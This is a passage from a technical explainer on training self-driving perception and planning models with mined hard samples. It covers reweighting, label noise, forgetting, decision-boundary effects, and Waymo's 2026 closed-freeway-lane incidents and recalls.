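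$$J(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i(\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i(\theta)$$

The first model has to stop early, since a large network may eventually memorise every training example and leave *E* empty.

In one of their tests, a model had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds in the training set appeared in front of water, so the model could use the background as a shortcut. Only about 1% of the photographs showed a waterbird on land. A pedestrian detector might similarly learn to associate people with pavements and crossings, and miss someone standing on a motorway.

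| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO trains a model to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest, and requires a group label for every training photograph. Just Train Twice achieved most of Group DRO's improvement on the worst-performing group without those labels, but lost four points of average accuracy.

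The set *E* contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. When Liu and colleagues replaced every example in *E* with a random one from the same group, accuracy on the worst group fell by only 0.7 points. This suggests that a developer mining for hard samples can train on clips similar to the ones its model failed on and doesn't need those exact clips.

However, the method needs a small validation set with group labels to choose λ and the stopping time. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy, the worst group's accuracy fell to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training. On the bird photographs, 119 labelled validation examples were enough, but someone had to know which groups to label. A developer can label people behind boards as a group once a car has braked late for one, but can't label a group that nobody has noticed yet.

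### Training a planner on hard cases only

Two Waymo studies from 2022 compared planners trained on hard cases with planners trained on everything. Bronstein and colleagues first trained a model to predict how difficult a situation is, using earlier simulations in which engineers had tested several planners on recorded driving. The training data included 5,600 segments that led to a collision or near miss and 80,000 that did not. The model then scored more than five million new ten-second segments without simulating them.

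The group sorted the segments into ten equal buckets by difficulty and trained a new planner on various mixtures. All the mixtures except the full set used a tenth of the data. These are the results on 20,000 randomly chosen test segments:

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure | Progress compared with the recorded drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
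| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Gradual shift to hard segments | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

"Any failure" includes leaving the road or the route. A random tenth of the data worked as well as all of it, so most of the ordinary driving added nothing measurable. The planner trained on the hardest tenth had fewer collisions but made less progress, and its advantage in total failures was only about as large as the statistical uncertainty. It also did no better, and in some respects worse, on the easiest segments, which it had hardly seen in training.

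The gradual shift is a curriculum, a planned change in the training mix over time. Each bucket *k* had the sampling weight

$$q_k(t)=(1-f_k)\,\alpha^{t}+f_k,\qquad \alpha=0.999975$$

where *t* is the training step and *f<sub>k</sub>* the bucket's average difficulty. At first every bucket supplied 10% of the examples. After 200,000 steps, the hardest supplied about 35% and the easiest about 1%. This gave the lowest overall failure rate, although the planners that concentrated more heavily on hard segments had fewer collisions in the most difficult tests.

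Imitation has a weakness that no mixture can remove. Recordings show what good drivers did, but contain no penalty for hitting something. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, therefore combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a planner drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties. Their planner π maximised

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\delta^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{human}}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

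The first term adds up the rewards *R* for the planner's own actions *a* in situations *s*, with later rewards counting slightly less. It penalises coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The second term is larger when the planner gives a high probability to the human driver's action, and β sets its weight.

The group trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, or on the hardest parts of Waymo's driving according to Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty model. A failure here means a collision or leaving the road:

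| Method | Training data | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all tests | Progress compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | All | 9.7% | 4.4% | 99% |
| Imitation | Hardest 10% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation | Hardest 1% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 94% |
| Combined | All | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95% |
| Combined | Hardest 10% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Combined | Hardest 1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 75% |

Both methods did better when trained on the hardest 10% of samples than on all of them, but did worse with the hardest 1% than with the hardest 10%. Pure imitation declined more, because it learns about normal driving only from ordinary recordings. The combined planner also traded some progress for safety, covering 12% less distance than the human driver. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance without making the planner much less safe.

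A third method, a more advanced form of imitation, failed in 2.5% of all tests when trained on all the data, slightly less often than the best combined planner. The advantage of reinforcement learning was therefore confined to difficult situations. The simulator also replayed other road users exactly as recorded, so they could not brake as real drivers might have. Of 40 failures of the combined planner that the group examined, 15 occurred because another vehicle drove into the planner's car after it had left its recorded path.

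### Newer planners

Developers now often train a planner with supervised learning first, then use reinforcement learning only on the cases it still handles badly. *FactorDrive* (2026) ran its planner through the full training sets of two public benchmarks after supervised training, and used only the cases with poor results for reinforcement learning. These were 4,910 of 103,288 cases in one benchmark (4.8%) and 6,407 of 20,438 in the other (31.3%). The percentages differ so much partly because *FactorDrive* selected cases by an overall driving score in one benchmark and by distance from the recorded path in the other.

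The mathematics of a common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, shows why easy cases are of little use at this stage. (*FactorDrive* uses a variant of it.) The planner proposes several paths for the same scene, and the method compares each path's score *r<sub>i</sub>* with the group's:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes paths with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more likely. If four paths score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful one gets +1.7 and the others −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, no path is better than the rest and the planner learns nothing. The most useful cases are therefore those that the planner sometimes solves. For a case it never solves, the developer needs a demonstration or a reward that distinguishes a bad path from a worse one.

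Selecting by difficulty alone also has limits when the developer adds new recordings. In one experiment, training on 2,400 clips chosen by MOSAIC, which Dimlioglu and colleagues base on fitted curves called scaling laws, matched training on the full pool of 4,141. In the larger experiment described earlier, the planner's score for staying on the drivable road rose from 83.9 to 93.6 with MOSAIC's clips and to 90.5 with the same number of random clips. Staying on the road was the planner's weakest skill among those with a large effect on its total score.

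The most useful city ran out of clips after about 3,700 selections, and no selection method can fix that shortage. The method also assumes that the benefits of different kinds of data are additive. This assumption could fail for an ODD extension if snow clips and night clips are each useful, but driving in snow at night requires clips that show both conditions together.

### When the label is wrong

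A good model can have a high loss on a mislabelled example, just as it does on a hard one. Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to a pedestrian the annotators missed. The labelled class, "background", gets 0.1, so focal loss keeps 81% of the cross-entropy loss. This error then contributes as much loss as about 1,770 correctly labelled pedestrians detected with the same confidence, compared with about 22 under ordinary cross-entropy.

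Training twice has the same weakness. A dataset of a million examples might have 5,000 with wrong labels and 1,000 real hard cases that the first model gets wrong. If the first model also disagrees with all the wrong labels, the set *E* has 6,000 members, and 83% of them are labelling errors. With λ = 20, the share of wrong labels in training rises from 0.5% to 9%.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), 30% random label errors in the bird photographs reduced Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group from 90.6% to 52.2%. Few driving datasets have that many class errors, but a set of mined samples might, because mining selects mislabeled samples along with hard ones.

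The simplest remedy is for people to check the labels of the selected examples before training gives them extra weight. In the example above, that means checking 6,000 labels instead of a million. Automatic remedies are cheaper, but they can remove edge cases too:

- The losses in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) do the opposite of focal loss and give less weight to examples whose label the model considers unlikely. The man behind the plywood, with a correct label and a predicted probability of 0.02, would lose weight as well.
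- *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a model's predictions with the labels throughout training. For hard but correct examples, the model agrees with the label at some times and not at others, while for mislabelled ones it mostly keeps disagreeing. An example so unusual that the model never learns it would probably look mislabelled.
- *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully labelled set to choose the weights for all other data. Almost all mislabelled examples from rare groups ended up with weights close to zero. For the plywood case, the careful set would have to include people behind boards.

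*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) gives extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can pick out. A simple rule can describe people carrying large flat objects, but not labelling errors scattered at random. In tests with random errors, the method worked much better than Just Train Twice, which mainly gave extra weight to the mislabelled examples. But errors in driving data follow patterns. Annotators tend to miss small and half-hidden objects, and lidar boxes are least accurate around fast vehicles. A simple rule can pick out those groups too, so the method would give extra weight to their errors.

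### When no answer is certain

Training can also waste updates on examples that are correctly labelled but ambiguous. The faint cluster of laser points described earlier, for example, is a pedestrian in 60% of cases and a post in 40%. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67 on such clusters, about six times its loss on an easy example whose correct class it gives a probability of 0.9. Focal loss with γ = 2 raises the ratio to about 170. Many of the model's updates then go to clusters it cannot learn to tell apart, and a large network may memorise which of them were posts.

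*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) subtracts the part of the loss that training cannot remove. A second model learns from separate held-out data, and each training step selects the examples with the largest difference

$$\ell_{\text{current model}}(x,y)-\ell_{\text{held-out model}}(x,y)$$

Suppose the held-out data includes people in costumes but nobody behind a board. With invented losses, the selection might look like this:

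| Example | Current model | Held-out model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead in daylight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Faint cluster labelled "post" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Car wrongly labelled "pedestrian" | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Person in a dinosaur costume | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Man behind a sheet of plywood | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

The method correctly skips the first three and selects the costumed person. But it also skips the man behind the plywood, because the second model was trained on no more examples of such people than the first. To make the method work for a new kind of edge case, the developer has to add some of the mined examples to the held-out data.

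Labels that record disagreement between annotators can also help. If 7 of 11 annotators call an object a pedestrian, the label can be 0.64 for "pedestrian" and 0.36 for "something else". The loss is then lowest when the model predicts those probabilities. A single label would push the model towards complete certainty, which is why *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025) links single labels on ambiguous data to overconfident predictions. Collecting eleven opinions on every object would be expensive, but a developer could do it only for mined samples. Annotators also often see more than the car did, for example by looking at later frames, so they may agree on an object that was ambiguous in the data the car had at the time.

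### Forgetting and replay

The developer can train a model from scratch on the old and new data together, or fine-tune the current one by continuing to train it from its present parameters. Fine-tuning on 1,000 new clips takes far less compute than retraining on millions. But if training uses only the new clips, errors on the old data no longer affect the loss, and the model can lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

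Imagine a planner with a single parameter *g*, the gap in seconds that it leaves to the car ahead. Suppose the best gap is two seconds on dry roads and five on snow, and that snow makes up a share ρ of the training data. The planner minimises

$$(1-\rho)(g-2)^2+\rho\,(g-5)^2$$

which gives *g* = 2 + 3ρ. Fine-tuning on snow alone leads to a gap of five seconds everywhere, and on a busy dry road other drivers would keep cutting in. A mix with 20% snow gives 2.6 seconds, which is too short for snow. A real planner also gets information about the road surface, so it can learn both gaps, but only if its training data includes both surfaces.

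The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. The Waymo studies support it only indirectly, because they trained separate planners instead of fine-tuning an existing one. Planners trained on few easy segments did worse on ordinary driving, and the curriculum that kept some easy segments largely avoided this. Ren and colleagues saw a similar side effect in their takeover experiment, where imitating the recordings improved the model overall but made it slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in.

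A random sample of old data contains too few rare cases for replay. If a developer has ten million old clips, including 200 of people in costumes, a random 1% contains only about two of those 200. The developer can keep all 200, along with every other hard case it has fixed, and sample only the ordinary driving at random. The set of hard cases grows with each round, so the developer has to choose its share of the mix again.

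Training from scratch on the full mix avoids dropping old data, but it takes much more computing time. It can also cause regressions, because a new model starts from different random values and may produce different outputs where data is scarce. Ullrich and colleagues write that Tesla's data engine reduces the risk of forgetting because the company updates its networks offline and tests them before putting them back in the cars. These tests can reveal a lost skill if one of them covers it. After fixing the plywood case, a developer would therefore add some of the clips to the replay data and keep others, from different encounters, for the tests.

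## What hard samples do to the decision boundary

After training on hard samples, a model may brake for more obstacles because it has learned to recognise them, or because it now brakes more readily in general, even on clear road. The difference is visible in a model with only one input, because its decision boundary is a single number.

### A boundary with one feature

Suppose a camera network computes one number *x* for each moment of driving, and a classifier uses *x* to decide whether to brake. *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 when the road is clear and on +1 when there is an obstacle ahead. The two curves overlap, so no boundary gets every case right.

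If π is the share of obstacles in the data, Bayes' rule gives the odds of an obstacle at *x*:

$$\text{odds}(x)=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,e^{2x}$$

A classifier makes the fewest errors if it brakes whenever the odds are above 1. Setting them equal to 1 gives the boundary:

$$x^*=\frac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Obstacles make up 0.1% of real driving in this example, but mining can raise their share of the training data:

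| Obstacles in training data | Boundary | Obstacles missed | False alarms on clear road | Errors per million moments of real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 99% | 4 per million | 997 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 18,400 |
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 159,000 |

A car that never brakes would miss 1,000 obstacles per million moments, and the classifier with the fewest errors does hardly better. Raising the share of obstacles in the training data to 10% prevents almost half of these misses but causes about 17,900 false alarms.

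If the car makes one independent decision per second at 30 mph, it brakes needlessly about every 66 hours, or 2,000 miles, with the boundary at 3.45, and about every 56 seconds, or half a mile, with the boundary at 1.10. Passengers would not tolerate braking that often, and a driver following closely might hit the car. On a real road, false alarms would come in clusters because neighbouring moments look alike. Real detectors separate the classes far better than this one, but moving their boundary involves the same trade-off.

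### What a miss costs

Counting errors treats a needless braking as being just as bad as a collision. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets the threshold by cost instead. If correct decisions cost nothing, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle is at least

$$p^*=\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 111 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/112, or 0.9%. With the real share of obstacles, the probability of an obstacle reaches 0.9% at *x* = 1.10, the same boundary that resulted when mining raised the share to 10%. A developer who mines up to that share is therefore treating a miss as 111 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

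Elkan recommends training on the data without rebalancing it and applying the costs afterwards. The developer can then change the threshold without retraining, for example to make the car brake more readily when nobody is behind it. But Elkan's argument against rebalancing concerns Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. A neural network that has seen very few obstacles may estimate their probability badly, and changing the threshold can't correct a bad estimate.

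A threshold also cannot make up for a weak feature. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would be −1.15. The car would then miss only 1.6% of obstacles, but it would brake in 56% of clear moments.

### Correcting for changed class shares

Raising the share of obstacles from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds at every *x* by the same factor:

$$\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999}=111$$

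A moment with a true 1% chance of an obstacle has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 111 gives 1.12 to 1, so the model outputs a probability of 53%. Dividing the model's odds by 111 restores the 1%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes. If class *k* has the share π′<sub>*k*</sub> in training and π<sub>*k*</sub> in real driving, and the model's output is *p*′, the corrected probability is

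$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\dfrac{\pi_k}{\pi'_k}\,p'(k\mid x)}{\sum_j\dfrac{\pi_j}{\pi'_j}\,p'(j\mid x)}$$

They also show how to estimate the real class shares from unlabelled data. The method corrects the model's outputs using a first guess at the shares, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. They trained a network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on data where one class made up 10%. The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got using the real shares.

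The estimated share of the smaller class averaged 14.7%, though, instead of the true 10%. This error hardly mattered in that test, but in the braking example an error of even one percentage point would be ten times the true share of obstacles. A developer would do better to measure the share of obstacles on a random, labelled sample of ordinary driving.

### Why the correction fails for mined samples

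The correction assumes that the added obstacles are a random selection of all obstacles. Saerens and colleagues make this condition explicit by requiring the developer to choose examples only by their label, not by *x*. Mining violates the condition by design, since it selects obstacles that are difficult for the model.

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, work out what happens then. Let *a*(*x*, 1) be the probability of keeping an obstacle with feature *x*, and *a*(*x*, 0) the probability of keeping a clear-road example with the same feature. The odds in the selected data are

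$$\text{odds}_{\text{selected}}(x)=\text{odds}(x)\cdot\frac{a(x,1)}{a(x,0)}$$

If selection depends only on the label, the last factor is constant, like the 111 above. If it also depends on *x*, each part of the input space needs a different correction.

Their own method keeps each example with a probability equal to the current model's error on it. If the model gives an obstacle a probability of 0.1%, for instance, the method keeps that example with a probability of 99.9%. Applied to the braking example, with a model whose probabilities are all correct, it gives:

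| *x* | True probability of an obstacle | Chance of keeping an obstacle | Chance of keeping clear road | Share of obstacles in the selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1.10 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 3.45 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | 96% | 50% |

At every value of *x*, half of the selected examples are obstacles, so a new model trained on them alone would predict a 50% chance of an obstacle regardless of *x*. The constant correction would lower that prediction to 0.1% everywhere, and the car would never brake, even at *x* = 5.

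Fithian and Hastie correct for the selection by multiplying the new model's odds by the old model's odds at the same *x*. If the form of the model is right and the old model is good, the result has only twice the variance of a fit to all the data. In the braking example, this method would need only about 0.2% of the examples. So a developer can train on mined samples and still get correct probabilities if it knows how likely each sample was to be selected. That likelihood is hard to determine when the samples come from takeovers, ensemble scores and human reviewers' judgement.

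Even random selection within each class can mislead if the model is too simple. In an invented example by Fithian and Hastie, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. Their model allows only one effect of oatmeal. Fitted to the whole population, it gives an estimate that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. Fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then corrected by a constant, it gives a factor of 0.44. Rebalancing changed which people most influenced the fit, and a constant correction cannot undo that.

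### Selection bias in active learning

The same problem affects the training loss. When a developer labels mostly difficult clips, their average loss is higher than the average over all driving, so training lowers the wrong average. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that remove this bias. Suppose the developer labels *M* clips from a pool of *N*, one after another, and selects the *m*-th with probability *q<sub>m</sub>* from those still left. Its loss then gets the weight

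$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

For example, a developer might label 100 clips from a pool of 1,000. If the first clip was ten times as likely to be selected as it would be at random, its weight is 0.19. If it was half as likely, its weight is 1.90. For a fixed model, the weighted average loss equals the average loss over all driving, apart from random error.

The formula requires every clip in the pool to have some chance of being selected. A program that always takes the highest-scoring clips does not meet this condition, but the developer can fix that by choosing a small share of clips at random.

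Removing the bias improved the trained model in linear regression, where each example affects the whole fitted line. But it made both loss and accuracy slightly worse in a neural network of about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias, overfitting, which makes the training loss too low. Selecting difficult examples makes the loss too high, so the two biases partly cancel, and removing only one can make the model worse. The experiments used simple images and few labels, so they do not show how large either bias is in a driving model trained on millions of clips.

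Developers of driving software may also want to leave some of the selection bias in, because missing a difficult pedestrian is so dangerous that these cases should count for more than their frequency. When measuring how well a finished model drives, however, they should correct for the bias, since a score on mined clips is a poor guide to performance on the average mile.

### Why weights can lose their effect

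Oversampling and focal loss both change how much each example counts in training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that such weights may make no lasting difference. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weightings.

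A network that can separate all its training examples does not have to trade errors on one class for errors on the other. Imagine that it has found a direction in which the nearest clear-road example lies at 0 and the nearest obstacle at 2. Let *c* be the boundary between them and *k* the steepness with which the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) rise. For confident predictions, the usual loss shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundary. If the obstacle has the weight *w*, the two examples contribute about

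$$e^{-kc}+w\,e^{-k(2-c)}$$

which is smallest at

$$c=1-\frac{\ln w}{2k}$$

With a weight of 111, the boundary is at 0.53 when *k* is 5, at 0.95 when *k* is 50 and at 0.995 when *k* is 500. Further training keeps raising *k*, because greater confidence lowers the loss on examples the model already gets right. The boundary therefore drifts back to the midpoint, where it would have been without the weight.

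A new example can move the boundary permanently. If mining finds an obstacle at 0.6, the midpoint moves from 1 to 0.3, whatever weight the developer gives it. Repeating the obstacle at 2 a hundred times does not move the boundary permanently. Removing examples can also change which ones are nearest, and Byrd and Lipton found that discarding part of one class had a lasting effect on the network's predictions.

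The first braking classifier behaves differently because its two bell curves overlap. No boundary on *x* can separate them, so the weights affect the final boundary however long training runs. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for linear models, weights affect only how fast training approaches its final boundary if the classes are separable, but shift the boundary itself if they are not.

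### How much this matters in practice

The effect of weights fades slowly. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the remaining difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, so the bound after a million steps is still half of what it was after a thousand. In Byrd and Lipton's test with a language model, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually fine-tune that model for three or four.

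Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that weighting the loss helps a network learn rare classes sooner. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it was learning all four at a similar pace by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, distinctions between rare classes take about √*R* times as long to learn as those between common ones, where *R* is the ratio of their frequencies. Weights remove this delay but don't change the final result.

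Continually changing the weights to favour hard samples does not avoid the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that very wide networks still end up close to the unweighted result if training continues until the error is zero and each weight settles at a positive value. The theory covers Group DRO, which clearly helped the worst group of bird photographs in the experiment described earlier. The two results are compatible because, as Zhai and colleagues note, Group DRO loses its advantage only after long training without regularization (a penalty or other restriction that keeps the network from fitting its data too closely).

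Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, changed the loss instead. They used one that falls like 1/*z* with distance *z* from the boundary, much more slowly than an exponential. In the example with nearest points at 0 and 2, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{kc}+\frac{w}{k(2-c)}$$

and the best boundary is at 2/(1 + √*w*). With a weight of 111, that is 0.17 for every value of *k*, so longer training does not cancel the weight. In their tests on photographs of animals and faces, the new loss beat the ordinary one by up to nine percentage points when both used weights. Their theory also suggests much larger weights than usual. For classes with a ratio of 10 to 1, it calls for a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

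Weighting may also have limits. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer and finds that, in a simplified model with too many parameters for the number of rare examples, no weight equalizes the two classes' error rates.

Driving models probably seldom reach the point where sample weights stop mattering, because their training data is huge and contains ambiguous and mislabelled examples. How much a weight matters then depends on when the developer stops training and how strongly they regularize the network. A weight of 10 that worked well in one release may have a different effect in the next, so the developer has to measure it each time.

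### A shift, a bend or a new feature

Adding hard samples can change the boundary in three ways, often at the same time. One is a global shift, in which the model brakes more readily everywhere, as it did when the boundary on *x* moved from 3.45 to 1.10. A global shift always reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data and on how the developer scores errors. *Loss Landscape Topology Reveals Why Simple Baselines are Competitive* (2026) measured how far rebalancing methods moved the boundaries of networks that classify points in laser scans. On one dataset, with an imbalance of 641 to 1, methods that hardly moved the boundaries scored 80% to 81%, about the same as plain training, while two that moved them a lot scored about 68%. On a second dataset, with a milder imbalance, one of those two did best. The score penalises both false alarms and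 misses, so a developer who cares far more about misses might accept a lower score.

A local bend changes the boundary only around the new samples. A large network can memorise a clip of the man with the sheet of plywood, including his jacket and the shop behind him, and brake whenever a nearly identical image appears. If an encounter had to match the clip in ten independent details, and one encounter in 25 matched each detail, only about one in 100 trillion would match all ten. Because matches are so rare, the bend would hardly ever cause a false alarm or prevent a miss.

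A newly learned feature changes the input to the decision. For example, the network might learn that feet moving below a board belong to a person. In the braking example, a better feature might move the centres of the two bell curves from −1 and +1 to −3 and +3. With obstacles still at 0.1%, the best boundary would be at 1.15. Misses would fall from 99% to 3%, with 17 false alarms per million clear moments. Moving the boundary on the old feature could not achieve both rates.

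### Telling them apart

All three changes can correct the system's errors on the clips that the developer added, so a test on those clips cannot distinguish the changes. The developer needs at least two other test sets: new encounters of the same kind, recorded in other places with other people, and a random sample of ordinary driving.

It also has to compare the models at the same false-alarm rate. In the braking example, the retrained model misses 54% of obstacles and the old one 99%, which looks like great progress. But if the developer lowers the old model's threshold from 50% to 0.9%, it also misses 54%, with the same 1.8% of false alarms. Retraining achieved nothing that a change of threshold could not have done. These are the results to expect when one kind of change dominates:

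| Test | Global shift | Local bend | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the added clips | Fewer misses | Fewer misses | Fewer misses |
| New encounters of the same kind | Fewer misses | Hardly any change | Fewer misses |
| False alarms in ordinary driving | More | Hardly any change | No increase |
| New encounters, at the old false-alarm rate | No improvement | Hardly any improvement | Fewer misses |

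The developer can also subtract the old model's log-odds from the new model's at each moment of ordinary driving. If the boundary shifted only because the class shares changed, the difference is the same everywhere (ln 111 = 4.7 in the example). If the boundary bent locally, the difference is close to zero except near the added clips. If the model learned a new feature, the difference varies with what is in the scene and is large, for instance, where people's feet are visible below an object.

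Byrd and Lipton checked for a shift in the decision boundary by giving their cat-and-dog classifiers pictures of other things, such as lorries and ships, and counting how many they called dogs. A driving developer could similarly count how often a pedestrian detector reports people in scenes that contain none.

They also measured how often differently weighted models agreed on the same test image. The average was 82%, compared with 78% for models that had the same weights but different random starting values. Each weighted model's answer was a majority vote of nine training runs, which tends to raise agreement. Still, two networks may disagree on a fifth of difficult images even when the data is unchanged. A developer therefore needs a baseline, and should retrain several times with and without the new samples before attributing a changed decision to them.

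Even when the network learns a real new feature, it may learn the wrong one. If every added clip of a large board also shows a person, the network can learn to report a pedestrian whenever it detects plywood. It would then pass the test on new encounters with people carrying plywood, and false alarms might hardly rise, since boards are rare in ordinary driving. To check, the developer can change one thing at a time in simulation, replacing the board with a mattress or leaving the board against a wall with nobody behind it. A model that has learned to recognise the person should still report a pedestrian behind the mattress and none at the wall.

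## When fixes do not generalise: overfitting to found failures

A model that has learned to report a pedestrian whenever it detects plywood has overfitted to the found failures. It has improved more on the collected failures than on unseen failures of the same kind, such as a man carrying a mattress.

Two other problems can look like overfitting to found failures from outside, because in both cases a company announces a fix and its cars then misbehave again. One is a regression, in which an update breaks something that used to work. The other is that the tests may no longer be a reliable measure of performance, because developers kept adjusting the software until it passed them.

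| Problem | What went wrong | How a developer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to found failures | The fix covers only the collected examples and close copies | Test on new failures of the same kind |
| Regression | The update changed behaviour that was right before | Compare the old and new versions case by case |
| Overused tests | The software fits the tests better than it fits the road | Test on data that has not influenced any decision |

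### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, received new software in June, and drove into closed lanes again in the autumn. According to the company's recall report to NHTSA on the spring events, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

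On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction lanes differently, by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Measures designed for closed ramps and planned roadworks may not help much when a car has to interpret a row of cones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 driving systems. It said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These causes need different fixes. Training on more pictures of cones can teach a model to recognise a construction zone, but it won't help if the system recognises the zone and the planner still enters it to avoid another hazard.

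The new software addressed both causes and also slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo added measures outside the software too, such as better identification of planned roadworks and more help from remote staff. This was a broad fix, and the cars still entered closed lanes a few months later:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions, then better handling of closures |
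| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area | Freeway restrictions, a recall and new software from 16 June |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume | |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | An update on 6 November |
| Probably 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed by cones | |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways | No freeway driving in any market |
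| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles | Still developing a remedy |

The autumn figures come from Waymo's second freeway recall (26E086), as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The stated aim of the November update was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. That wording could describe either a change of routes or a better model.

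*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Besides the construction zones, the DMV pointed to a car on Highway 280. A video shows that car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). At the end of November, the company still had no final remedy.

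Reports differ on the date of the last three entries. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said that three cars entered a closure on US 101 on 5 November. That was the day before the update, so those entries would be no evidence against it. Waymo's own filing, as Rivers reports it, gives 9 November. Waymo has the cars' logs and gains nothing from a date that makes its update look worse, so the later date is more likely. (The DMV may also have meant a different group of cars, already among the eight events.)

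Even with the later date, it isn't clear whether the update helped. Eight events in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If the three cars entered the same closure, they count as one new event, and the chance of at least one event in three days at the old rate is

$$1-e^{-3\times 8/37}\approx 0.48$$

If the update had halved the rate, the chance would still be 28%. The entries show only that the update did not solve the problem completely.

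They also resemble the May entries, since cones marked the closed lanes both times. The June software therefore seems to have covered too few cases of the kind of failure it was meant to fix. But the number of closures the cars passed correctly in between is unknown and might be large.

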